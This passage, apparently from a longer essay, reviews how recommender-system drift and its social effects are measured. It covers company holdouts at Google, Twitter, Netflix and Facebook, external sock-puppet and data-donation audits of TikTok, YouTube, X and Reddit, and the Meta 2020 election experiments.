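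*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes experiments at Google in which treatments typically lasted about three months. Across ten changes to ad load and ranking, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten. The paper attributes the change to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for users and the business.

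Google ran these tests on browser cookies rather than people, so anyone who cleared their cookies dropped out of the long-term groups. The engineers thought it unlikely that long-lived cookies had produced the result, because ad quality predicted the learning so consistently. That argument is reasonable, but a recommender team with logged-in users should avoid the problem by assigning accounts to test groups.

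Others have since studied the same question in feeds and music. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to measure how members' behaviour changes over time in response to different ads. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) assigned almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listeners' long-run sensitivity to ads was about three times what a shorter test would have suggested.

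### Twitter's chronological holdout

When Twitter introduced its personalised feed in 2016, it left out a random 1% of users worldwide. They continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. By 2020 this group included nearly two million daily active accounts. Huszár and colleagues used data from April to August 2020 to compare it with a sample of 4% of users who had the personalised feed.

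They measured amplification:

amplification = (share of the personalised group reached / share of the chronological group reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reach 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, amplification is 100%. The study covered 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries. In every country except Germany, the personalised feed amplified the main party of the right significantly more than the main party of the left. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Parties of the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

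Amplification of individual politicians, however, had no significant relationship with party. This is possible because a party's reach depends on how much its members' audiences overlap. Two politicians who each reach 10% of users give their party a reach of 10% if they reach the same people and 20% if they reach different ones. The choice of labels mattered too. Using one set of media bias ratings, Huszár and colleagues found that the feed amplified partisan American sources on both sides more than centrist ones, and the right slightly more than the left. With another set, the main difference was that the feed amplified partisan left sources unusually little. A company that tracks political drift should therefore choose its unit of analysis and its labels before seeing any results.

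This holdout ran for several years, but the published results cover only a few months of it. They estimate the difference between a ranked and an unranked feed in mid-2020 but don't show whether that difference had grown since 2016. To measure drift, Twitter would have had to publish the same figures every year. Even those figures would have compared the recommender with a chronological feed, not with the 2016 recommender. A chronological feed does have an advantage over a frozen model, which gets worse as new posts appear, because "newest first" means the same thing in any year.

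### A frozen recommender at Netflix

The Netflix experiment is the closest published case to keeping an archived model in service. It lasted 60 days, between February and April 2025, and included 8,559,252 subscribers. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the treatment group got every improvement as Netflix released it. Netflix periodically runs tests like this on a small fraction of its members.

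Aridor and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each title's share of recommendations and adding up the squares. An even split between two titles scores 0.5, and a 90/10 split scores 0.82. After 60 days of updates, recommendations were 5.7% less concentrated than in the control group and plays were 1.2% less concentrated. The share moved from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, and the long tail barely changed. Viewing hours rose by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played rose by 1.2%.

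Several of the simulations described earlier found that recommenders concentrate consumption, so this is useful evidence to the contrary. But the study compared engineers' improvements with no improvements, rather than a recommender with no recommender, and it lasted two months, which is little time to capture slow changes in users.

The holdout also can't separate the effects of individual updates. Netflix changed the design and training of its ranking models, the weights on actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, the rankers for particular screens, and the model's input data. Netflix had tested each change separately, and a company that keeps those results can at least compare the sum of the individual effects with the total effect measured by the holdout. All of the paper's authors worked for Netflix, so its findings call for the same caution as the companies' own results on reinforcement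 learning.

### Facebook's ad-free group and the use of surveys

A company can't tell from its logs whether users are glad of the change it has measured. Facebook's long-running holdout, which has kept 0.5% of users free of ads in the main feed since 2013, illustrates what a survey adds. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) explain that Facebook uses a scrambled version of each user's ID to assign her to a group when she joins, so the experiment keeps gaining users.

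In spring 2022, the team surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries. Each user saw one offer, between $5 and $100, to give up Facebook for a month. Some of those who accepted would actually get the money, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The median valuation, the offer that half of the users would refuse, was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them. The difference was not statistically significant.

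The logs, however, clearly showed that users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. A team that measured value by time spent would have concluded that the ads made the service noticeably worse, which the survey didn't support. But the survey could reliably detect only differences of about $3.18 (10%) or more, so it might well have missed a real loss of 5%. Five of the seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the research.

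Few people answer such surveys, and the response rate was 3.1% in the ad-free group but 2.4% in the other. To correct for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to be selected, to start the survey or to answer the main question. The results were similar without the weights. Weighting can only correct for characteristics the company has recorded, which may not include dissatisfaction with the service.

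The survey took place once, in 2022, so it can't show a trend. To measure drift, the imaginary video service should ask random samples from both the holdout and the main group the same question at a fixed interval, perhaps every three months. The question could be "In the past week, did we show you anything you wish you hadn't seen?" A company that surveys people only after a scandal will have no normal period to compare with. The wording, translation and position of the prompt should stay the same. If the team changes any of them, it should run the old and new versions side by side for one round.

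### Spillovers and departures

Holdout users still share a platform with everyone else. Huszár and colleagues note that people with the chronological feed saw posts that others had found through the personalised one. They expect this made the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of personalisation.

Creators cause a similar problem. If the imaginary service's newer models encourage people to make distressing videos, those videos also enter the holdout's catalogue. The newer models may therefore have caused part of the holdout's rise from 4.0% to 4.6%, but comparing the groups will not detect this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the same limitation for ads. They estimated what happens when one user stops seeing ads, which could differ from what happens when everybody does. Assigning whole countries to the old model would capture more of the spillover,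 but there are few countries and they differ in many ways.

Information can also leak into the holdout through its training data. If the old system keeps retraining on everyone's logs, it learns from behaviour that the newer system shaped. If it retrains only on the holdout's logs, it has 1% of the data and may get worse for that reason alone. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, warn that separating the data can make an experiment behave differently from the eventual launch. Neither option avoids the problem, so the company should record which one it chose. Information can also leak the other way. Twitter used differences between its two groups to improve the personalised feed, so the holdout influenced the system it was meant to measure.

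Departures are harder to notice because averages can improve when unhappy people leave. Suppose 900 users rate a feed 8 out of 10 and 100 rate it 2, for an average of 7.4. If half of the unhappy group leaves, the average rises to 7.7 even though nobody is happier. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that changed people's feeds. Users who had been drawn to toxic posts shared fewer of them, but they also shared fewer posts overall. In a follow-up survey, they seemed to spend more time on other platforms, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.06). A fall in toxic sharing can therefore be partly due to people using the platform less.

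The best protection is to report on everyone originally assigned to each group, including those who left, and to survey some of the leavers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked how long users in each group had been on Facebook. The medians differed by only 11 days, which is reassuring. But both medians were over 11 years, so at least half of the people surveyed had joined before the experiment began in 2013. The paper says that the ad-free group had never seen ads in the feed, which is hard to reconcile with those join dates unless the early users had seen no feed ads before the experiment.

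### When short tests reverse

Companies launch most changes after a test of two weeks or less. Sigerson and colleagues summarise a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, and give examples in which such a test would have been misleading.

Facebook kept a random group of users on a version of its ranking formula with fewer terms for content quality, such as the term that demotes clickbait. After one month, these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the holdout group. When Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications, time on the service fell at first but was higher a year later.

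Most of the experts thought that such reversals are rare and that the public literature exaggerates them because they make good stories. They have some evidence for this. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But a two-month test would have missed Facebook's two-year reversal if it happened late. Teams also tend to stop tests that start badly, so there is less evidence about how bad early results develop. The workshop concluded that systematic public evidence is scarce. Short tests usually seem to get the direction of an effect right, but we can be much less confident of this where content quality is involved, which is where the oversight metrics matter most.

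The size of an effect is less reliable than its direction. According to the workshop, when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its long-run size. If the effect grows along an exponential curve like Google's, a seven-day test captures only about 15% of it. The recommender's learning adds further delay. Luo and colleagues tracked users for two months to trace the effects of the week-long sleep campaign described earlier.

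A company can use a long holdout to check whether the gains measured in its short tests add up. Suppose the imaginary service launches 40 changes in a year, and each tests at a 0.1% gain in viewing time. Together they should add about 4.1%. If the main group watches only 2.5% more than the holdout at the end of the year, some of the gains faded, overlapped or never existed. The team should make the same comparison for distressing content, because a rise of 0.03 points per launch is too small for most tests to detect, but 40 of them add up to 1.2 points.

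## Measuring drift from outside

An outside auditor has no holdout or archived model. She can record what a service recommends today, record it again next year, and try to work out why the two records differ. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that researchers have long recognised the value of repeated audits, yet most audits are still one-offs.

### Sock puppets and their controls

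In a sock-puppet audit, automated accounts imitate users and record what the platform recommends to them. The method suits the definition of drift because a script can imitate the same new user in any year.

Auditors usually run puppet accounts in pairs. Both accounts start at the same time, and one does something extra, such as watching every cooking video to the end. If cooking later makes up 30% of that account's feed and 10% of the other's, the 20-point gap is the effect of that behaviour plus noise. To measure the noise, the auditor also runs pairs in which both accounts do the same thing.

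Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, improved the control by cloning TikTok accounts. They replayed one account's network traffic to give several new accounts the same viewing history, and TikTok treated the copies indistinguishably. The researchers could then skip cooking videos on one copy and mark them "Not Interested" on another. Cloning shows how an action affects the recommendations for a given viewing history, but only on the day of the test, so measuring drift requires repeating the experiment.

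Scripted puppet accounts behave crudely. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model choose the actions of 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024. Each account followed one of 14 written personas. Accounts with the same persona followed the same rules but differed in the age, gender or location they showed the platform. These details had almost no effect on the feed when averaged over all personas, but they changed it for some personas, in varying directions. An audit that tracks only an average over all its puppets could therefore miss drift that affects groups in opposite ways.

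Puppets are also nearly always new accounts. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, warns that new accounts may not reflect how the system treats people with a long history. A series of puppet audits can show that the service has changed how it treats new users, but it is weaker evidence of how treatment has changed for someone who joined in 2019.

### Records from real users

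In data donation, users give researchers their own platform records, which people in the EU can request under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). These records cover time before the study began, which sock-puppet accounts cannot recover.

Zannettou and colleagues found in donated TikTok viewing histories that people liked a growing share of recommended videos over time, according to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025). Like a company's own logs, the histories alone can't show whether the recommendations improved or the users changed. Donors are also volunteers who still use the service, so comparing donors from 2023 and 2026 mixes drift with changes in who stays and who volunteers.

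A browser extension records the feed as a person scrolls, so it can capture items that the platform's own files leave out. It records nothing from before it was installed, and it doesn't cover the phone app. Kaplan and colleagues cite an estimate that about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices. In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) say it is also hard to keep volunteers active and to separate the platform's influence from everything else in their lives.

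Comparing two feeds for the same person removes part of that problem. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) analysed the algorithmic and chronological Twitter (now X) feeds of 806 Americans. Milli and colleagues had collected the feeds in February 2023. Three quarters of the participants leaned left, so the main analysis matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 who leaned right. Elon Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and the algorithmic feeds of 179. News organisations such as the Associated Press were less visible in the algorithmic feeds.

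Right-leaning accounts gained more from the algorithm than left-leaning ones. That difference disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and a few other traits. This doesn't show that Musk's attention caused the difference, since he may have replied to accounts that the algorithm had already made prominent.

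This covers 17 days, so it is a baseline for drift but doesn't measure it. Adding results from other studies may not produce a reliable series, because their methods differ. Twitter's own holdout covered mid-2020. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used puppet accounts that saved 50 posts from each feed twice a day in November 2022. Efstratiou and colleagues summarise its result as a small, consistent skew towards right-leaning authors. Morosini and colleagues found that X amplified right-leaning content in November 2024.

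All four studies found a rightward tilt, which is decent evidence that some tilt persisted through a change of owner. But one measured the reach of political parties, two looked at authors or accounts, and one labelled the content of posts, so we can't tell whether the tilt grew. To find out, somebody would have to calculate the same measure from the raw feeds of each period. This is possible for February 2023, because Milli and colleagues published their data.

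### Feeds that are the same for everyone

Reddit's r/popular ranks the most active posts on the site and shows every visitor the same order, so an auditor can study it without sock-puppet accounts or volunteers. For *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), Chan, Choi and colleagues saved the feed's top 100 posts every two minutes for about eleven months, from March 2022 to February 2023. They collected 134,661 posts and analysed a random 10,000.

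Chan and colleagues estimated what predicts whether a post in the top 50 will still be there two minutes later. Doubling the number of comments raised the odds by 92%, and doubling the votes from the last ten minutes raised them by 161%. Doubling the share of comments that were toxic or removed raised the odds of staying in the top 50 by only 3%, but raised the odds of staying in the top 10 by 17%. Doubling a post's score (upvotes minus downvotes) lowered the odds by 48%. This is strange for a popularity ranking, and they suspect that the score is correlated with something they didn't observe.

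These estimates pool all eleven months, so they don't show whether the ranking changed. An analyst could check by fitting the model to each month's snapshots separately. If the effect of comments jumped in September, for example, the formula may have changed around then. She would still have to rule out a change in visitors' habits, because posts also attract comments by being near the top.

*Global YouTube Trending Dataset (2022-2025)* (2025) covers three years of YouTube's Trending feed, but few public feeds have a record this detailed. The main limitation of such records is that personalised feeds can drift while the public feed stays the same.

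### The TikTok replication

Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two earlier studies of what influences TikTok's For You feed, one by Boeker and Urman and one by Vombatkere and colleagues. They collected their data in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman's study.

An audit of TikTok's website ran 17 scenarios. In each, a control account and a test account simultaneously scrolled through 250 videos per session, over four sessions about a day apart. Depending on the scenario, the test account connected from another country, watched certain videos for longer, liked videos, or followed creators. In one scenario, both accounts did the same thing, to measure noise.

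The earlier studies found that following a creator influenced the feed most, and that watching a video had about as much influence as liking it. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the most influence and following came second. Liking had an effect only when the account liked videos on set topics. The earlier studies also found little extra effect from watching more than 75% of a video, but in 2025 watching a video four times had a strong effect.

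This ranking depends on the metric. One metric was popularity, on the theory that a feed moves to more niche videos as it learns a user's interests. The table shows how much the average play count changed between the first 125 videos and the last 125:

| What the test account did | Control | Test account |
|---|---|---|
| Liked or followed at random | −18% | −67% |
| Liked by set interests or creators | −66% | −64% |
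| Watched random videos longer | −38% | −2% |
| Watched videos of interest longer | −64% | −70% |

The controls in the first two rows followed the same script, watching every video to the end up to a time limit, yet their results differ by 48 points. That gap is about as large as the largest apparent effect in the table, so the effects may not be real. The metric suggests that random likes and follows personalise the feed strongly, while watching random videos longer seems to do the reverse.

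The ranking that puts watching first comes from a different metric, which counts two videos as similar if they share a hashtag or if a hashtag on one contains a hashtag on the other ("cat" and "cutecat"). Similarity between test and control feeds fell by 2.1 points when the test account watched random videos longer, and by 1.4 points when it chose which videos to watch longer by interest. Similarity stayed level or rose for the other actions. The differences are small, and most scenarios ran only once.

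A stricter metric applies the Jaccard index to the two videos' hashtags. When the country changed, similarity by this index was about a tenth of that among American controls. By the looser metric, similarity fell only from 80–90% to about 65%.

The noise baseline is uncertain too. Mosnar and colleagues found an average Jaccard similarity of 10% between identical accounts, compared with 35% in the study by Boeker and Urman, and they conclude that feeds have become much more diverse. However, they also report 25–38% among the American controls in the location tests, which is hard to reconcile with 10%.

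After the audit, the team requested the accounts' data under the GDPR. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected. Following may therefore have lost influence only because the website no longer passes follows to the recommender. That would be a real change at TikTok, but most people wouldn't notice it because they use the app.

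The replication took about nine person-months over five months. One earlier team's code lacked essential parts, and the other's was no longer accessible. TikTok's page structure changed several times during the work. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty a livestream. TikTok banned five accounts before the audit ended and 15 afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team gave up there.

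Someone who repeats the test today no longer gets the same findings, but it is still unclear whether TikTok now gives less weight to follows.

### YouTube misinformation, 2019 and 2021

In March 2021, Tomlein and colleagues repeated part of an audit that Hussein and colleagues had run in mid-2019. They used the same five conspiracy topics, the same scoring and as many of the same videos as they could. Between the two audits, YouTube had promised to reduce misinformation.

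Each puppet watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and saved the search results and recommendations it received. People then labelled each video as promoting the theory (1), neutral (0) or debunking it (−1), and the recommendation score was the average label. Because puppets with the same settings shared only about 70% of their recommended videos, the team ran ten per topic.

The average score for recommendations went from −0.07 to −0.04, which is not statistically significant. Scores for individual topics changed much more. Moon-landing recommendations improved from −0.08 to −0.32. Vaccine recommendations worsened from −0.28 to about 0, as the share of debunking videos fell from 29% to 9% and the share of promoting videos rose from 1% to 8%.

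YouTube's recommender didn't necessarily cause these changes. The pandemic had brought many new vaccine videos, one busy channel accounted for part of the change in flat-earth results, and searches for "chemtrails" now returned a Lana Del Rey song. The puppets also watched 40 videos in 2021 but 20 in 2019, and the comparison used recommendations from the end of the 2021 run but from the last ten videos of the 2019 run.

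The result is still useful for checking the company's promise, because vaccine recommendations had become worse for this kind of viewer, whatever the cause. A claim about the algorithm would need more evidence.

### Automating the test user

Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, propose letting reinforcement learning choose the puppet's actions. The auditor picks a target, such as sad videos about mental health, and a classifier scores each recommended video from 0 to 1 on topic and on sadness. The reward is

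1 − (distance from the target) / √2

With the target at (1, 1), a video that scores 0.6 on topic and 0.8 on sadness earns the agent a reward of 0.68. Over thousands of videos, the agent is meant to learn which actions bring the feed to the target fastest.

The live test on TikTok was much simpler, because the full version would have taken too long and TikTok limited how much the accounts could watch. The puppet liked any video that the classifier rated above a threshold and skipped the rest. There were eight experiments of about 150 videos each, including a control. When the puppet targeted pets or sports, it got two to three times as many videos on that topic as the control did. Targeting sadness alone made no visible difference, but targeting sad videos about mental health brought twice as many of them as the control got at first and three times as many by the end.

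This is a good way to find out how easily someone can reach harmful content, but using a learning agent makes drift hard to measure. If the agent reaches the target in 80 videos this year and 120 next year, the platform may have changed or the agent may have learned a worse strategy. The auditor should freeze the learned strategy and reuse it in each wave. Le and colleagues ran each experiment once, so their results also lack a noise baseline.

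Sock-puppet accounts driven by a commercial language model have a similar weakness. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to decide which videos each account would watch and like. If the provider withdraws or alters the model, the next wave of the audit will have different test users.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports a three-wave audit of language models that screened start-up pitches. The models consistently favoured founders from elite universities, but the size of the bias changed, and the audited models did not stay available. Providers had not kept to their notice periods in either of the two cases the researchers could check. An auditor planning waves a year apart is probably better off with a model whose weights she can store.

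Pecher and colleagues audited feeds in September 2025 and January 2026 but gave the accounts different assignments, so the two runs are not waves of the same audit. In September, 64 accounts each took one side of a topic, or no side if the topic was neutral, while the four accounts in January followed both sides of US politics. The "personalisation drift" in the study's title is change within one account's feed over nine or fifteen days, not behavioural drift.

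### Separating the causes

Suppose an auditor runs pairs of accounts in two waves a year apart. The test account watches distressing videos to the end, and its control skips everything. She also takes a random sample of new uploads each time. The shares of distressing videos are:

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | 30% | 34% |
| Control accounts | 10% | 18% |
| New uploads | 5% | 9% |

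Looking only at the test accounts, she would report a rise of four points. But the gap between test and control accounts shrank from 20 points to 16, so watching such videos now has less effect on the feed. The controls get many more of them, at twice the rate among uploads in both years. The simplest explanation is that the supply grew and the recommender treats it much as before. (Some of that growth may still be exogenous feedback from the recommender.)

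Next she has to check the four-point fall in the gap against the noise. The margin of error is roughly

2 · s · √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the gap across pairs and n is the number of pairs in each wave. If s is 8 points, ten pairs give a margin of 7.2 points, so the fall could easily be chance. Forty pairs give 3.6, which is just enough.

A random sample of uploads is often hard to get. On X, the chronological feed is a partial substitute. Elsewhere, an auditor with access to a research interface may be able to use that, but she should query it immediately. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that some posts recorded by puppet accounts had become unavailable by the time researchers queried the platforms' interfaces.

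The test accounts are the one part the auditor controls, so she can test changes to them directly. If she has to rewrite her script or replace its language model, she can run the old and new versions side by side for one wave. If the old version no longer works, she can run both models on the archived videos from the first wave and count how often their actions differ.

Even then, the remaining difference may not come from a change in the algorithm. If it does, the cause could be retraining or an engineer's edit. A sudden change across many topics is better evidence of an edit than a slow change in one topic.

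### A minimum design

A small team could keep up something like this:

- Fixed scripts. Write down what each account watches, likes and skips, for how long, and on which app version. Use rules that will still work in five years: Mosnar and colleagues had to replace interests tied to a past sports event. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes a useful extra step, which is to check each account's feed for the intended personalisation before measuring anything else.
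- A noise baseline. In every wave, include identical pairs as well as test pairs, and use the differences between them to decide how many accounts the audit needs.
- Repeated waves. Run one every three months, with a second run a week later. The two runs in a wave show how much the results vary with the news and with chance. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, makes the same distinction between closely spaced runs, which measure short-term stability, and long-term change.
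- Real locations. Proxy servers are not always in the country they claim, as Mosnar and colleagues discovered. For *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, the researchers used machines physically in the country, and used each puppet only once so that no history carried over.
- Archived content. Save the recommended items, their order and the time on the day of collection, including the video or its transcript where the law allows. Relabel the old items whenever the classifier changes.
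- Metrics chosen in advance. Pick one main metric before the first wave and report at least one other, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.
- Published code and data. Release both after each wave, with a log of every repair. Publishing the scripts beforehand would make it easier for the platform to recognise the accounts and ban them, or to treat them unusually well.

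*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) argues that audits running for weeks or months could show whether a platform's changes have improved its compliance. This works best with several audit waves from before the change, because with only one, an auditor can't tell a response to the change from a trend already under way.

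## Tying drift to social effects

Suppose repeated audits show that a video app recommends more distressing footage to comparable users than it did three years ago, and a newspaper concludes that the app has made people anxious. That conclusion depends on three claims: the recommendations changed, people's exposure changed, and people or institutions changed as a result. Sock-puppet audits support only the first claim.

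A type of content can make up a larger share of recommendations while users see less of it. If distressing videos rise from 4% to 7% of recommendations while the average user's daily viewing falls from 100 videos to 50, that user sees 3.5 distressing videos a day instead of 4. Exposure can also rise without changing anyone, because people may scroll past the content, disagree with it or have seen it before.

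Institutions also respond to feeds. The leaked Facebook report on how European parties reacted to the 2018 formula is thin evidence of this, because a party was judging its own output, but the experiments on politics and wellbeing described below measured only individuals.

### Variety in films and music

The "filter bubble" is the idea that recommenders trap people in ever more similar content. Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Filter Bubble*, tested it on 21 months of records from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They measured how alike films were using the tags that users had attached to them. They compared two groups of users with each other, and the start of users' histories with the end, according to *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*, a post by GroupLens, the research group behind the study.

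The films that the site recommended became slightly more alike over time. But users who watched recommended films narrowed their viewing less than other users did, and they rated films more highly. This is decent evidence that the recommendations narrowed, but weaker evidence about their effect on users, because users chose whether to follow them, and someone who enjoys variety may be more willing to try a suggestion.

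*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) offers an explanation based on simulation. The people in its model judge unfamiliar items by similar ones they have already tried, so they narrow their choices even without a recommender. Recommendations slow this narrowing for each person but also make different people's choices more alike.

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) found a less favourable pattern in music. People's listening was less varied when it came from algorithmic recommendations. Those whose listening became more varied over time shifted from recommendations towards music they chose themselves. These are correlations, and they may have another explanation. Someone who wants background music for work, for example, may choose an automatic playlist because its songs resemble each other.

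Anderson and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment and found that recommendations worked better for listeners with less varied habits. This result helps a company decide whom to target, but it doesn't show whether recommendations narrow anyone's listening.

Later studies suggest that the answer depends on the comparison. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) examined what happened when people adopted Spotify. Adopters listened to a larger set of music, which by itself makes any two listeners more likely to overlap. After adjusting for this, the study found that adoption made listeners less alike and that the effect grew over time. This is the effect of the whole service, including its huge catalogue, so the recommender may have contributed little.

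*Follow the guides* (2021) separated algorithmic recommendations from those made by editors. The two could have opposite effects on variety, depending on the type of listener. The study also compared users' listening with French radio stations, which tended to repeat songs more than users did but often played more songs by less popular artists. A listener's feed could therefore narrow for years and still be less repetitive than the radio.

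The Netflix experiment had the advantage of random assignment, but both groups used a recommender, so it can't show how having one affects variety.

All these studies describe what people consumed. A listener whose plays become more uniform may still like everything she liked before, as in the two-topic feed, where behaviour converged while tastes stayed fixed. Someone who documents a loss of variety should say whether each user's consumption became less varied or users became more alike, and what the loss is measured against, before describing it as a change in taste.

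### Extremism and what viewers look for

Early critics of YouTube claimed that its recommender led ordinary viewers step by step towards extremist videos. Sock puppet accounts are a poor test of this claim because their viewing is scripted. Tomlein and colleagues, for example, programmed theirs to watch 40 conspiracy videos. Their results show what YouTube offers a viewer with that history, but not how many real people become such viewers, or whether those people would have looked for the videos anyway.

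To separate the recommender's effect from a viewer's own demand, we need to know what she would have watched if she had only followed recommendations. A counterfactual bot is an automated account used to estimate this. Suppose a volunteer donates a year of her viewing history. The bot replays the first six months so that the platform treats it like her, then watches only what the platform recommends. If 20% of her later viewing was extremist but only 8% of the bot's was, she was seeking out more extremist content than the platform recommended. If the bot's figure was 30%, the platform was recommending more of it than she chose to watch.

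The comparison estimates the recommender's contribution only after the six months of user history that the bot replayed. The recommender had already influenced that history, and the comparison doesn't measure this earlier influence.

Later evidence has mostly gone against the strong form of the early claim. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of YouTube's algorithm and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles. The experiment in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* also provides weak evidence of user demand for toxic posts, since users drawn to them seemed to spend more time elsewhere after their feeds changed.

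A small average effect can hide a serious effect on a few people. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* that about 1% of users accounted for most reshares of misinformation around the 2020 US election. Suppose an experiment has 10,000 people in each group, and a change to the feed shifts only 1% of the people who receive it, by half a standard deviation. The average shift is then 0.005 standard deviations, but by the holdout formula given earlier, the smallest shift the experiment can reliably detect is about 0.04.

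If the researchers had identified that 1% in advance, they would have 100 people in each group and could reliably detect a shift of 0.4, so they would probably find it. An experiment that finds no average effect is therefore good evidence against mass radicalisation but poor evidence about the people most at risk.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments on recommenders and politics took place during the 2020 US election. Meta ran them on Facebook and Instagram with outside academics. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation and 193,880 agreed to take part.

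Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual feed on Facebook and Instagram with one that showed the newest posts first. Another experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 randomly chosen Facebook users, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). A third experiment ranked posts from politically like-minded sources lower. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, had a randomly chosen group deactivate their accounts, from samples of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users.

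| Change | Length | What people saw | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 3 months | On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content rose by over two thirds, and uncivil content fell by almost half | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| No reshared posts | 3 months | Less political news; content from moderate sources rose from 22.6% to 26.2% | No significant change in polarisation |
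| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | Like-minded content fell by about a third | No measurable change on eight measures |
| Account deactivated | 6 weeks | Nothing on that platform | Fewer self-reported net votes for Trump, but short of the threshold set in advance |

The measures of polarisation covered disagreement on issues and "affective polarisation" (how much people dislike the other side). The first three experiments are strong evidence that ranking changes exposure, but they found no sign that three months of altered exposure changed political attitudes.

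The rise in untrustworthy content in the first row is a rise in its share of what people saw. People with the chronological feed also spent much less time on the platforms, and a user who saw 41% fewer posts would have come across about as many untrustworthy ones as before. People spent some of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube, where the experiment had no control over what they saw.

### The emergency changes that the study did not report

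An experiment of this kind compares a new feed with the usual one, so its result depends on the usual one staying the same. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's news feed while the experiment was running, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. The control group's feed was therefore partly an emergency feed, which Meta had altered to limit false claims of voter fraud.

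Jackson (2024) describes some of the changes in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. Jackson had helped to write a leaked memo that covers 12 of the 63 changes, prepared for the congressional committee on the attack of 6 January 2021. One type of change reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that the post was hate speech or incitement, so a post with a confidence of 40% would lose 40% of its distribution. Other changes demoted posts with keywords about election fraud and publishers with low news-quality scores. Another stopped Facebook from recommending groups less than 21 days old.

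Meta turned these changes on and off at different times. It withdrew the demotion of posts about voter fraud on 30 November, restored it after the 6 January attack, and ended it at the end of January. It withdrew the proportional demotions in early December and also restored them after the attack. The limit on new groups apparently stayed in place.

Bagchi and colleagues then estimated how much the usual feed had changed. They used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, and counted an outlet as untrustworthy if the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check judged its factual reporting to be mixed or low. From election day, 3 November 2020, until 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.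 Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the temporary changes might account for a considerable part of that gap.

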